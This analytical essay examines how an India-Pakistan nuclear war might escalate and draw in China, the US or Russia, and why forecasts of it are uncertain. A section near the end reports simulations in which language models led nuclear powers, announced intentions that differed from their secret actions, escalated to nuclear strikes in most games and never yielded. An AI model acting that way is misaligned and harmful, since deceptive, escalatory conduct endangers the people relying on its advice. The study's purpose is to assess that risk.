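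Asim Munir rejected the claims of outside help, although Pakistan's defence minister had said it was normal for Pakistan and China to share satellite information. China's foreign ministry said its defence cooperation with Pakistan did not target any third party. India has published no intercepts or images to support Singh's account, but the account is plausible because Pakistan has few satellites of its own and the Chinese and Pakistani air forces train together. There is no good evidence that Chinese personnel took part in the fighting.

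Such help could be harder to contain after a nuclear explosion. If Chinese satellites showed Pakistan where Indian missile launchers were, India would see China as helping to aim a strike on its nuclear forces, and might try to jam the satellites or dazzle them with lasers. India also destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of about 300 km in a 2019 test, though many reconnaissance satellites fly higher. The United States reportedly gave India real-time intelligence during a border clash with China in December 2022, so Beijing might suspect American help with any Indian move against its satellites. These acts would still fall far short of combat, since neither jamming nor destroying a satellite kills anyone.

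### Chinese or American dead

Perhaps 20,000 Chinese citizens live in Pakistan. Many work on power stations, roads and ports, including the Chinese-built reactors near Karachi and at Chashma in Punjab. If they were spread evenly among Pakistan's 250 million people, a weapon that killed 700,000 would kill about 56 of them. The toll could be several times higher in Karachi, where many work. Chinese technicians at an air-defence site would also be close to a likely Indian target.

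China has tolerated the killing of its citizens abroad before. Militants in Pakistan killed nine Chinese workers on a bus near the Dasu dam in 2021 and five more near Besham in 2024, and China demanded better protection. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three people, China allowed angry protests and accepted compensation. Indian weapons would probably kill Chinese citizens by accident, and India could say that Pakistan had used nuclear weapons first. China's leaders would enter the fighting only if they believed that India had aimed at Chinese people, or felt they could not survive politically without a military reply.

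Far more Americans live in India than in Pakistan, so Americans are more likely to die in India, from a Pakistani weapon on a large city. An American president might well strike Pakistan after thousands of such deaths. A stray missile that hit an American ship in the Arabian Sea would be a weaker reason to attack. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and Washington accepted Iraq's apology. An American attack on Pakistan would bring the United States and China into conflict only if China defended Pakistan by force, which it has never promised to do.

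### A second front in the Himalayas

India and China fought a short war over their border in 1962, and a brawl in the Galwan valley in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. The two countries agreed in October 2024 to pull back from the last places where their troops were in a standoff, but both keep large forces nearby.

China has used its border with India to help Pakistan without fighting. During the India-Pakistan war of September 1965, it gave India three days to dismantle military posts on the edge of Sikkim, then extended the deadline and dropped the demand when the war ended. China's most likely move now would be a similar threat. It could keep Indian mountain divisions away from Punjab at little risk by moving a few brigades forward.

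Shooting between China and India would probably start only if one side misjudged the other. India might strip its border with China of troops to fight Pakistan and then, seeing Chinese movements, attack first to hold a pass. Or Indian aircraft might hit Chinese workers on the road through Pakistani Kashmir, and China might retaliate where it is strongest along the border. Beijing might also decide that Pakistan was about to collapse and that only pressure in Ladakh could stop India.

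Sood gives reasons to think a fight between India and China would stay conventional. Both countries have no-first-use policies, the disputed ground is remote, neither threatens the other's existence there, and neither used nuclear rhetoric after 2020. He limits this judgement to fighting in eastern Ladakh, and he warns that China could behave differently if it saw the United States as a threat to its survival. His reasoning would also be weaker during a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because India would be readying its forces, including its longest-range missiles, and Chinese officers would have to guess where India meant to aim them.

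China would gain little from taking Himalayan territory while radioactive dust drifted over the region, and it would make an enemy of a country that had just shown it would fight a nuclear war. The United States could also stay out of the fighting, as it did in 1962, when it flew arms and transport aircraft to India but sent no combat troops. If it again offered only weapons and intelligence, the second front would remain a war between China and India.

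### A race for Pakistan's weapons

If Pakistan's government collapsed in a nuclear war, China could reach the country's warheads at least as fast as the American teams that have trained to secure them. Kashgar, in western China, is about 700 km from Islamabad, while the nearest large American base, in Qatar, is about 2,300 km away. China's leaders would have a motive to act, because loose warheads near Xinjiang would worry them and they would not want American soldiers to examine weapons whose early design Western officials believe came from China.

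American and Chinese troops could then meet at the same storage site, each unsure whether the other had come to guard the warheads or to take them. That could happen only if Pakistan's army lost control of several sites, and both powers knew where the sites were and sent troops without talking to each other. Pakistan's generals would almost certainly invite the Chinese before the Americans. If Chinese troops came by invitation, Washington would have a strong reason to stay away, because an American landing would mean fighting China as well as Pakistan.

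The more likely danger is an American raid in Pakistan that Beijing learns of only when the helicopters appear. China might move troops towards its short border with Pakistan, and American commanders might think they were coming to support Pakistan's army. A telephone call beforehand could reduce that risk, but the Americans might not make it for fear that China would warn Islamabad.

### Alerts that feed on each other

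The United States, Russia or China could be drawn into the fighting even without forces near South Asia. The United States might raise its nuclear alert to warn Pakistan against a second nuclear strike, or simply because officers follow procedure after a nuclear explosion. China might disperse its mobile missiles in response, and Russia might respond to both. Sood describes a nuclear chain in which the rivalry between India and Pakistan is loosely linked to the one between India and China, and both are linked to the one between the United States and China.

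A small model shows why a third power makes this worse. Suppose each power has its own reason to raise its alert by b steps, and adds k further steps for every step that each rival takes. With two powers, each settles where a = b + ka, and with three, where a = b + 2ka. So

a = b ÷ (1 − k) for two powers, and a = b ÷ (1 − 2k) for three

If b is one step and k is 0.3, two powers stop at about 1.4 steps and three stop at 2.5. If k is 0.5, two powers stop at 2 steps and three never stop. These numbers are invented, and real governments do not react by formula, but three powers may find it harder to keep a crisis stable than any two of them would.

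The one good test came in October 1973, when the United States raised its alert and the Soviet leadership discussed the matter and chose not to raise its own, so k was close to zero. Leaders in Moscow did not believe that Washington wanted a war over Egypt. Russian and Chinese leaders would have even less reason to think that the United States would attack them over a Pakistani weapon fired at an Indian tank column, so they might also hold back if Washington told them what it was doing and why. An alert that coincided with a crisis over Taiwan or in Europe would be much harder to explain.

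### A misread launch

India and China share a border, so an Indian missile flying north could alarm Chinese radar crews. From western Rajasthan, Islamabad is about 820 km almost due north, and Kashgar is about 1,490 km away, only some 11 degrees further east. A missile to Kashgar would take about nine minutes. By the simplified physics that gave seven minutes between the two capitals, a missile must reach a speed of √(gR) to cover a distance R, which comes to

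- 2.8 km a second for Islamabad
- 3.8 km a second for Kashgar

Good sensors could tell these apart soon after the engine stopped, within a minute or two of launch. A missile on an unusually steep path would take longer to identify, because it travels faster than it needs to for the distance it covers. A salvo of several missiles would also take longer.

False warnings of missile attack have been common, but no country has launched a nuclear weapon in response to one. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before they realised. Most of these alarms came in quiet times, when officers had good reason to doubt the warnings,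 and they would doubt them less after a real nuclear explosion in Pakistan.

China's leaders would fire only if they believed that India had attacked them without a motive and that it was too dangerous to wait for an impact. China's no-first-use policy and hidden missiles give them reason to wait. But Sood notes that China has been developing quick-launch missiles and an early-warning counterstrike strategy, which would shorten the wait. Kempkey and colleagues add that AI could shorten it further and deepen intelligence sharing between patrons and their partners. They are more confident that the risk would rise than that it would rise by much.

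### Russia between two partners

Russia is the least likely of the three to join. It doesn't border India or Pakistan and hasn't promised to defend either. Russians in the region are also mostly out of danger. The largest group in India probably works at the Kudankulam nuclear power plant, near the country's southern tip and roughly 2,000 km from the nearest part of Pakistan.

Russia has interests on India's side. India is one of the biggest buyers of Russian oil and still depends on Russia for fighters, tanks, submarines and the S-400 air-defence missiles that India used in May 2025. In a nuclear crisis, Russia could send spare missiles, share data from its early-warning satellites, and veto a Security Council resolution that blamed India. This support would become riskier if Russian specialists helped operate the S-400s and died in a Pakistani strike.

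Russia also needs China, which has become its most important trading partner since the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Article 9 of their *Treaty of Good-Neighborliness and Friendly Cooperation* (PA-X, 2001) requires the two to consult at once if either feels threatened, much as the Soviet Union once promised India. If India and China began shooting, both could ask Moscow to honour its friendship. Siding with India would endanger Russia's trade with China, and siding with China would lose Russia its largest arms customer. Moscow would therefore have strong reasons to offer to host talks, as the Soviet Union did in January 1966, when the leaders of India and Pakistan met in Tashkent to settle the war of the previous autumn.

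An American nuclear alert could still bring Russia into the fighting, because Russian commanders watch American forces whatever the reason for the alert. Russia might also try to take advantage in Europe while the United States was occupied with South Asia.

The larger change for India since 1971 is that it could no longer expect Russia to threaten China on its behalf. In 1971, Soviet divisions near Xinjiang gave China a reason to leave India alone. Russia has since sent much of its eastern army to Ukraine, and it now calls China its closest partner.

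## Why forecasts of such a war are so uncertain

No two nuclear-armed states have fired nuclear weapons at each other. The only nuclear attacks in war were the US bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and Japan had no nuclear weapons to fire back. Estimates of how likely an exchange between India and Pakistan is, or how it would develop, therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as past crises, expert opinion or war games.

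Past crises are only weak evidence of how likely nuclear use is. If each of the six since 1998 had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, all six would still have passed without it 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). At 1 per cent each, they would have done so 94 per cent of the time, so the record fits both estimates reasonably well. A very high danger is unlikely, since at 40 per cent each the two countries would have got through all six only about one time in twenty. None of the six led to nuclear use, so the record contains no cases of what happens after a first nuclear explosion.

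The six crises were also too different to treat as repeated trials. According to the Stimson Center study, India and Pakistan used several weapons in May 2025 that neither had possessed in 2019. The next crisis may differ just as much from the 2025 one.

Leaders have to estimate these risks anyway. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the American hawks wanted the option most likely to force the Soviet missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted the option that kept that risk lowest. A president choosing between them needed some idea of how small the risk was.

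### Counting past wars

Kempkey and colleagues try to learn from the Cold War whether smaller wars lead to wars between great powers. Their model of direct escalation multiplies four factors:

chance of great-power war = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × (1 − R₄)

- R₁ is the rate of smaller wars.
- R₂ is the share of them in which great powers become involved on opposing sides.
- R₃ is the share of those in which their involvement creates pressure to escalate.
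- R₄ is the share in which they defuse that pressure.

Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers into the formula and judge only which way AI would push the factors. The formula is also slightly muddled, because they present the result as the chance of a great-power war once a smaller war has begun, and that chance should not include R₁.

The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars, and none of them became a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful management of a high risk. One sign of that risk is that great powers often failed to deter attacks on their allies. In 24 of 58 cases that the political scientist Paul Huth studied, a commitment to defend an ally did not stop the adversary from escalating. In their view, the superpowers avoided war because their leaders could talk to each other, had hours to decide, kept some distance from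 the states they backed and recognised each other's nuclear red lines.

AI could weaken these protections by speeding up decisions and producing convincing disinformation, or strengthen them by improving early warning. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that AI raises the risk by an uncertain and "possibly small" amount.

But a count of zero does not show which factor kept the peace. Suppose that great powers back opposing sides in half of all smaller wars. If pressure to escalate follows in 40 per cent of those, and leaders fail to defuse it 5 per cent of the time, one smaller war in a hundred becomes a great-power war. If pressure follows in only 2 per cent, but leaders never defuse it, the result is the same. Either way, forty smaller wars would pass without a great-power war about two times in three. But if AI made leaders fail half the time, the risk in the first case would rise tenfold,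 while in the second, worse leadership could not raise it because leaders already fail every time.

The count of zero also depends on how one classifies the Korean War. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other there for more than two years, and Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Kempkey and colleagues treat Korea as a close call because it never became an open American-Soviet war. But they count China as a great power today, and if it was also one in 1950, the record is one in a few dozen. None of these wars involved a nuclear explosion, so the rate is weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would behave after one.

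Estimates of even much simpler rates can differ widely. In early May 2025, before India's strikes, the British magazine UnHerd (2025) published forecasts from the Swift Centre, a non-profit organisation that pays experienced forecasters. They estimated the chance of a clash with at least 100 uniformed casualties by 15 May. Some started from the two clashes of that size in the 35 years since 1990, which gives a little under 6 per cent a year, or about 0.2 per cent for two weeks. Another counted six smaller conflicts since 1971, one of which had clearly reached that size, and started from about 15 per cent, some 70 times as high. Both are defensible readings of the same history. The average forecast was 8.5 per cent.

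### What experts and forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest survey of nuclear specialists on this subject. It asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, the median superforecaster 1 per cent, and a sample of the American public 10 per cent. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

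Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. The table adds their own survey, with its yearly rates calculated by assuming a constant risk.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
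| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The yearly rates differ by a factor of more than 40, partly because the events range from a single bomb to the death of 800 million people. The 2005 experts gave a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack by 2015, and there was none. That is only weak evidence against their estimate, which also implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

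In the 2024 study, experts attributed 19 per cent of the danger to India and Pakistan, according to an online summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. That share of their median estimate is about 1 per cent by 2045, or roughly one chance in 2,000 each year. But the figure covers only wars that kill at least 10 million people, so a Pakistani nuclear strike on a tank column followed by one Indian weapon on an air base would not count. The survey therefore cannot show whether the experts thought nuclear use was unlikely or that it would probably stop early.

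It is unclear whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so, which let them learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice with nuclear war. The experts know more about the weapons and the governments, but they may have chosen their profession because the danger worried them.

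Survey results can also depend on where the respondents come from. In a survey by the Pakistani think tank CISS (2026), respondents agreed almost unanimously that populism and right-wing politics in India raise the risk of escalation. An Indian military think tank would be unlikely to get that result if it surveyed its own contacts. Williams and colleagues recruited about as many experts from South Asia as from the United States, which helps reduce this problem.

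Many forecasts give no numbers. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) reports that, on the anniversary of the 2025 fighting, the Washington Post wrote that another crisis was "probably not a question of if, but when". Because this forecast has no date, no event could prove it wrong. Phrases that seem precise can also mislead. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

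In *Will there be at least 1,000 deaths due to direct conflict*, RyanBeck (2025) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about a war between India and Pakistan on that scale before 2027, and 46 of them put the chance at 8 per cent. On a related question, forecasters put the chance of at least 100 deaths before 2050 at 99.9 per cent. Neither question covers nuclear weapons.

### What players did in war games

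War games at least let researchers watch people make decisions under pressure. In January 1999 the US Naval War College brought together diplomats, scholars and officers from fifteen countries for two days to play their own governments at the UN Security Council. *India and Pakistan* (Taylor, 2001) describes the scenario, set in 2003. Militants shoot down an aircraft carrying Indian ministers, India bombs Pakistan, and a ground war follows. When Indian forces threaten to cut Pakistan in two, Pakistan fires four nuclear warheads of about 20 kilotons, three at troops and one at the rail hub of Jodhpur. Experts from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimated that hundreds of thousands of people would be killed or seriously injured.

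In the exercise, the Indian delegation walked out. While the Council debated, the Indian player announced that his government had fired twelve nuclear weapons to destroy Pakistan's entire nuclear programme. American analysts estimated 15 million casualties, including one to two million dead. The five permanent members considered sanctions against Pakistan but declined to intervene militarily because they feared a world war. They then proposed that both countries stop fighting, give up their nuclear weapons and accept international security guarantees. Several delegates thought their own governments would be reluctant to provide those guarantees.

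This result bears on how India would retaliate and whether outside powers would join the war. The Indian player chose something close to the counterforce strike that Clary and Narang later thought would tempt India, rather than a matching reply or an attack on cities. The outside powers stayed out of the fighting. But India's response was one person's choice, and the organisers had scripted the Pakistani attack. Pakistan's senior delegate said afterwards that, left to himself, he would have sought a ceasefire before the attack.

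Players with more freedom have been slower to use nuclear weapons. In *An India-Pakistan nuclear war (in a war game)*, the Indian analyst Iyer-Mitra described a series of games that included a 2015 round in Dubai. The Pakistani players never used nuclear weapons first, despite what he called grave provocation. In one game a Pakistani battlefield nuclear weapon exploded, apparently because an Indian air strike had hit the missile carrying it. The Pakistani team ignored the explosion, to the Indians' surprise. Krepon imagined almost exactly this accident in the same year, but he thought games that began this way usually ended badly.

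The US Naval Postgraduate School has run its own series of crisis simulations with Indian, Pakistani and American experts. Its organisers met in Colombo in March 2013, and the Center on Contemporary Conflict's *South Asia Crisis Simulation Exercise 2.0* (2014) set out plans for a second round on escalation thresholds and the role of foreign governments. That round took place in Kuala Lumpur in February 2015. In *South Asian Stability Workshop 2.0 A Crisis Simulation Report*, Khan, Wueger and colleagues (2016) explain that they used it to retest patterns from the first round and to look for routes to inadvertent escalation in the air, at sea and on land. Retesting is valuable because one stubborn player may decide the outcome of a single game.

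In the newest games, held in Bahrain in February 2026, Indian and Pakistani participants played two invented countries, Yellow and Purple, that closely resembled India and Pakistan (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues 2026, *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach*). Each game began with a bombing in Yellow's capital and a Yellow air strike on Purple. The teams then played four rounds without knowing that the fourth would be the last. When they turned to the game's versions of the United States and China for help, the organisers refused it to see whether the two sides could stop by themselves.

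In the first game, Indians played Yellow and Pakistanis played Purple. Each side hit the other's bases while insisting it wanted to calm things down, and Purple stopped answering the telephone. The game ended with no sign of a ceasefire.

The participants swapped countries for the second game. As a round was ending, Yellow, now played by Pakistanis, hurriedly struck a Purple air base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. The Indians playing Purple took this for an attack on their nuclear force and moved battlefield nuclear weapons forward. They then set off a non-nuclear device to burn out electronics in a large Yellow city. The two sides still agreed on a ceasefire in the last round, timing it for 5 p.m., the hour the real ceasefire began in May 2025.

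| Game | First nuclear use | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Newport, 1999 | Scripted: four Pakistani warheads | Indian player fired twelve |
| Dubai, 2015 | Accidental: one Pakistani warhead | Pakistani team ignored it |
| Bahrain, first game, 2026 | None | Fighting still growing at the end |
| Bahrain, second game, 2026 | None, but battlefield weapons moved forward | Ceasefire |

Wheeler and colleagues think the second Bahrain game ended better because the players had begun to fear losing control of events more than they feared each other. That may be right, but two games are too few to establish it. The change of roles could also explain the result, since an Indian who accepts a ceasefire on Pakistan's behalf gives up nothing of his own. The organisers had also ruled out accidents, so nobody had to deal with an explosion like the one in Dubai.

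Before the first nuclear use, war games probably exaggerate the danger. Iyer-Mitra notes that they leave out cautious civil servants, worried businesses and regional politicians, and so "hurtle into war". Taylor found a similar bias when a group of American officials and executives discussed the Newport scenario in March 1999. The group expected rising tension alone to cause an international financial crisis, but when India and Pakistan fought at Kargil a few months later, the markets stayed much calmer. After a nuclear explosion, games could err in either direction. Players do not see burned soldiers or hear crowds demanding revenge, so they might find it easier to stop than real leaders would. But they also lose nothing by firing imaginary warheads, so they might escalate more readily.

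### Simulations with language models

Some researchers have replaced the players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of these models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 actions, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ran from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

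According to press coverage of the study, the models launched at least one tactical nuclear strike in 95 per cent of the games, which would be 20 of the 21. Strategic attacks were rare but did occur. Payne found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and that no model gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure. At most, the models reduced the violence.

These games between AI models are weak evidence about how governments in Delhi and Islamabad would act. The scenarios were set between two invented superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War, and every game had a winner. The results also depended heavily on the rules. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. If a time limit can change the results this much, the percentage of games that went nuclear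 probably reflects the design at least as much as anything about nuclear crises.

Language models are a poor stand-in for leaders. They are trained on text that includes Cold War strategy and presumably many thrillers, and they have no cities to lose or generals to persuade. Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that put human national security experts and language models through the same simulated American-Chinese crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, but no such patterns are known for the hours after a nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed country.

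These studies are more informative about the risk of letting software advise leaders in a crisis. Companies have since released newer models that might play differently, and researchers keep testing them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Payne's results would matter directly to India and Pakistan if either relied on such advice, but there is no public sign that either does in nuclear decisions.

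### Multiplying three guesses

Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that, within ten years, India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war that reaches cities and draws an outside power into combat. The obvious method is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply. The ranges below are invented, but a reasonable person could defend either end of each.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
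|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear exchange in the next ten years | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| Growth to attacks on cities, if there is an exchange | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Combat by an outside power, if cities are hit | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| All three | 0.001% | 0.8% | 800 |

The probability of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan lies somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 125. A government might reasonably ignore a risk at the low end of that range but spend a great deal to reduce one at the high end.

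An estimate reaches either end of the 800-fold range only if it is too low on every step or too high on every step. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out. If every value for each step were also equally likely on a logarithmic scale, nine-tenths of the results would fall between about 0.004 and 0.19 per cent, which is still a 46-fold range. But the errors are probably related. Someone who overrates the caution of political leaders will be too low on all three steps, so results near the ends of the range are more likely than if the errors were unrelated.

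The steps are also connected in reality. In a simple example, half of all possible exchanges are contained, with a 20 per cent chance of reaching cities and a 1 per cent chance that an outsider would fight if they did. The other half are runaway wars, perhaps with Pakistan's army collapsing, and their chances are 80 and 20 per cent. The averages are 50 and 10.5 per cent, and multiplying them gives 5.3 per cent. The true figure is 8.1 per cent, because most of the wars that reach cities are runaway ones. Multiplying works if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to imagine a war on cities before they estimate whether outsiders would fight.

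Attacks on cities could instead make outside powers less likely to join the fighting. The permanent members in the Newport game declined to intervene because they feared raising the stakes, and real governments might fear this even more once cities had been hit. If so, the highest figures in the table could not all be true.

The chain also leaves out some ways an outside power could enter the fighting. The United States, for example, could raid Pakistan's warheads after a single battlefield explosion, even if no city had been hit. If an outside power joined the fighting in 1 per cent of all exchanges, rather than in 1 per cent of only those that hit cities, the lowest estimate of outside combat would rise fivefold, to 0.005 per cent.

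Better evidence could most improve the first step, estimating the chance of nuclear use. India and Pakistan have had about two crises a decade since 1998, so a range of 0.5 to 5 per cent per decade means roughly 0.25 to 2.5 per cent per crisis. Yusuf and Zeb rely on public sources for their finding that Pakistan did not begin preparing its weapons in the crises they studied. If the United States released its intelligence on 2002, 2019 and the night of 9 May 2025, researchers could see how close each crisis came to nuclear use. Narrowing the range for the first step to between 1 and 3 per cent per decade would cut the total spread from 800-fold to 240-fold.

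The third step has the widest range, and narrowing it would help even more. Archives can show how near outsiders came to fighting in 1971, but today's leaders may not know what they would do. Those leaders could lower the figure by agreeing on some rules beforehand, and forecasters could then take the rules into account. Little can be done to narrow the range for the second step, because only a nuclear war would provide direct evidence of how one escalates.

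### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

The crisis of May 2025 allows a partial test, because several groups had published forecasts. Some were quite good. On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, users answering *When will the national military forces, militia, and/or law enforcement personnel* gave a 57 per cent chance that India would strike Pakistan outside Kashmir between 1 and 15 May. India did so on 7 May. That day, 24 forecasters on the site gave a 34 per cent chance that Pakistan would strike India outside Kashmir before 14 May (Good Judgment Open, 2025). Pakistan did so within a couple of days.

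| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| India strikes Pakistan outside Kashmir, 1–15 May | 57% | Happened |
| Pakistan strikes India outside Kashmir before 14 May | 34% | Happened |
| At least 100 uniformed casualties by 15 May | 8.5% | Depends on whether the wounded count |
| Indus Waters Treaty fully back in force by the end of 2025 | 67%, or 22% after 100 casualties | Did not happen |
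| Nuclear use | 0.1%, or 3.3% after 100 casualties | Did not happen |

The last three forecasts in the table come from the Swift Centre. About 70 soldiers and civilians died in the four days of fighting, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025), so fewer than 100 people in uniform were killed. But "casualties" normally includes the wounded, and Pakistan alone announced that 78 of its soldiers had been injured. The forecasters discussed deaths, and if only deaths count, they were right to think the threshold of 100 was unlikely to be reached. Their clearest error was thinking that India would probably restore the water treaty if the fighting stayed small. The treaty is still suspended.

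Some of the other successes are less impressive than they look. Metaculus' *Will conflict between India and Pakistan result in 100 deaths* (2025) closed with a forecast of 2 per cent for May and June, and the answer was no. But the site kept the question open until 6 June, nearly four weeks into the ceasefire, when a low forecast was easy to make. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will hostilities between Pakistan and India result in at least 100 total* (2025) closed with a correct forecast of 0 per cent, but it covered only the quiet months from June to September.

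After the ceasefire, the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) recalled that Toon and colleagues had also set their imaginary war in 2025. They wrote the scenario to calculate damage, not to forecast a war.

The Swift Centre's nuclear forecast matters most and is the hardest to judge. Its two figures, weighted by the 8.5 per cent chance of heavy casualties, give about a 0.4 per cent chance of nuclear use in the crisis, and three-quarters of that comes from the unlikely case of heavier fighting. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, but that was also the likely outcome under a forecast of 5 per cent. If the two forecasts were considered equally likely to be right at the start, India and Pakistan would have to get through more than 60 such crises without nuclear use before the lower one became twenty times as likely as the higher, which would take about 300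 years at two crises a decade.
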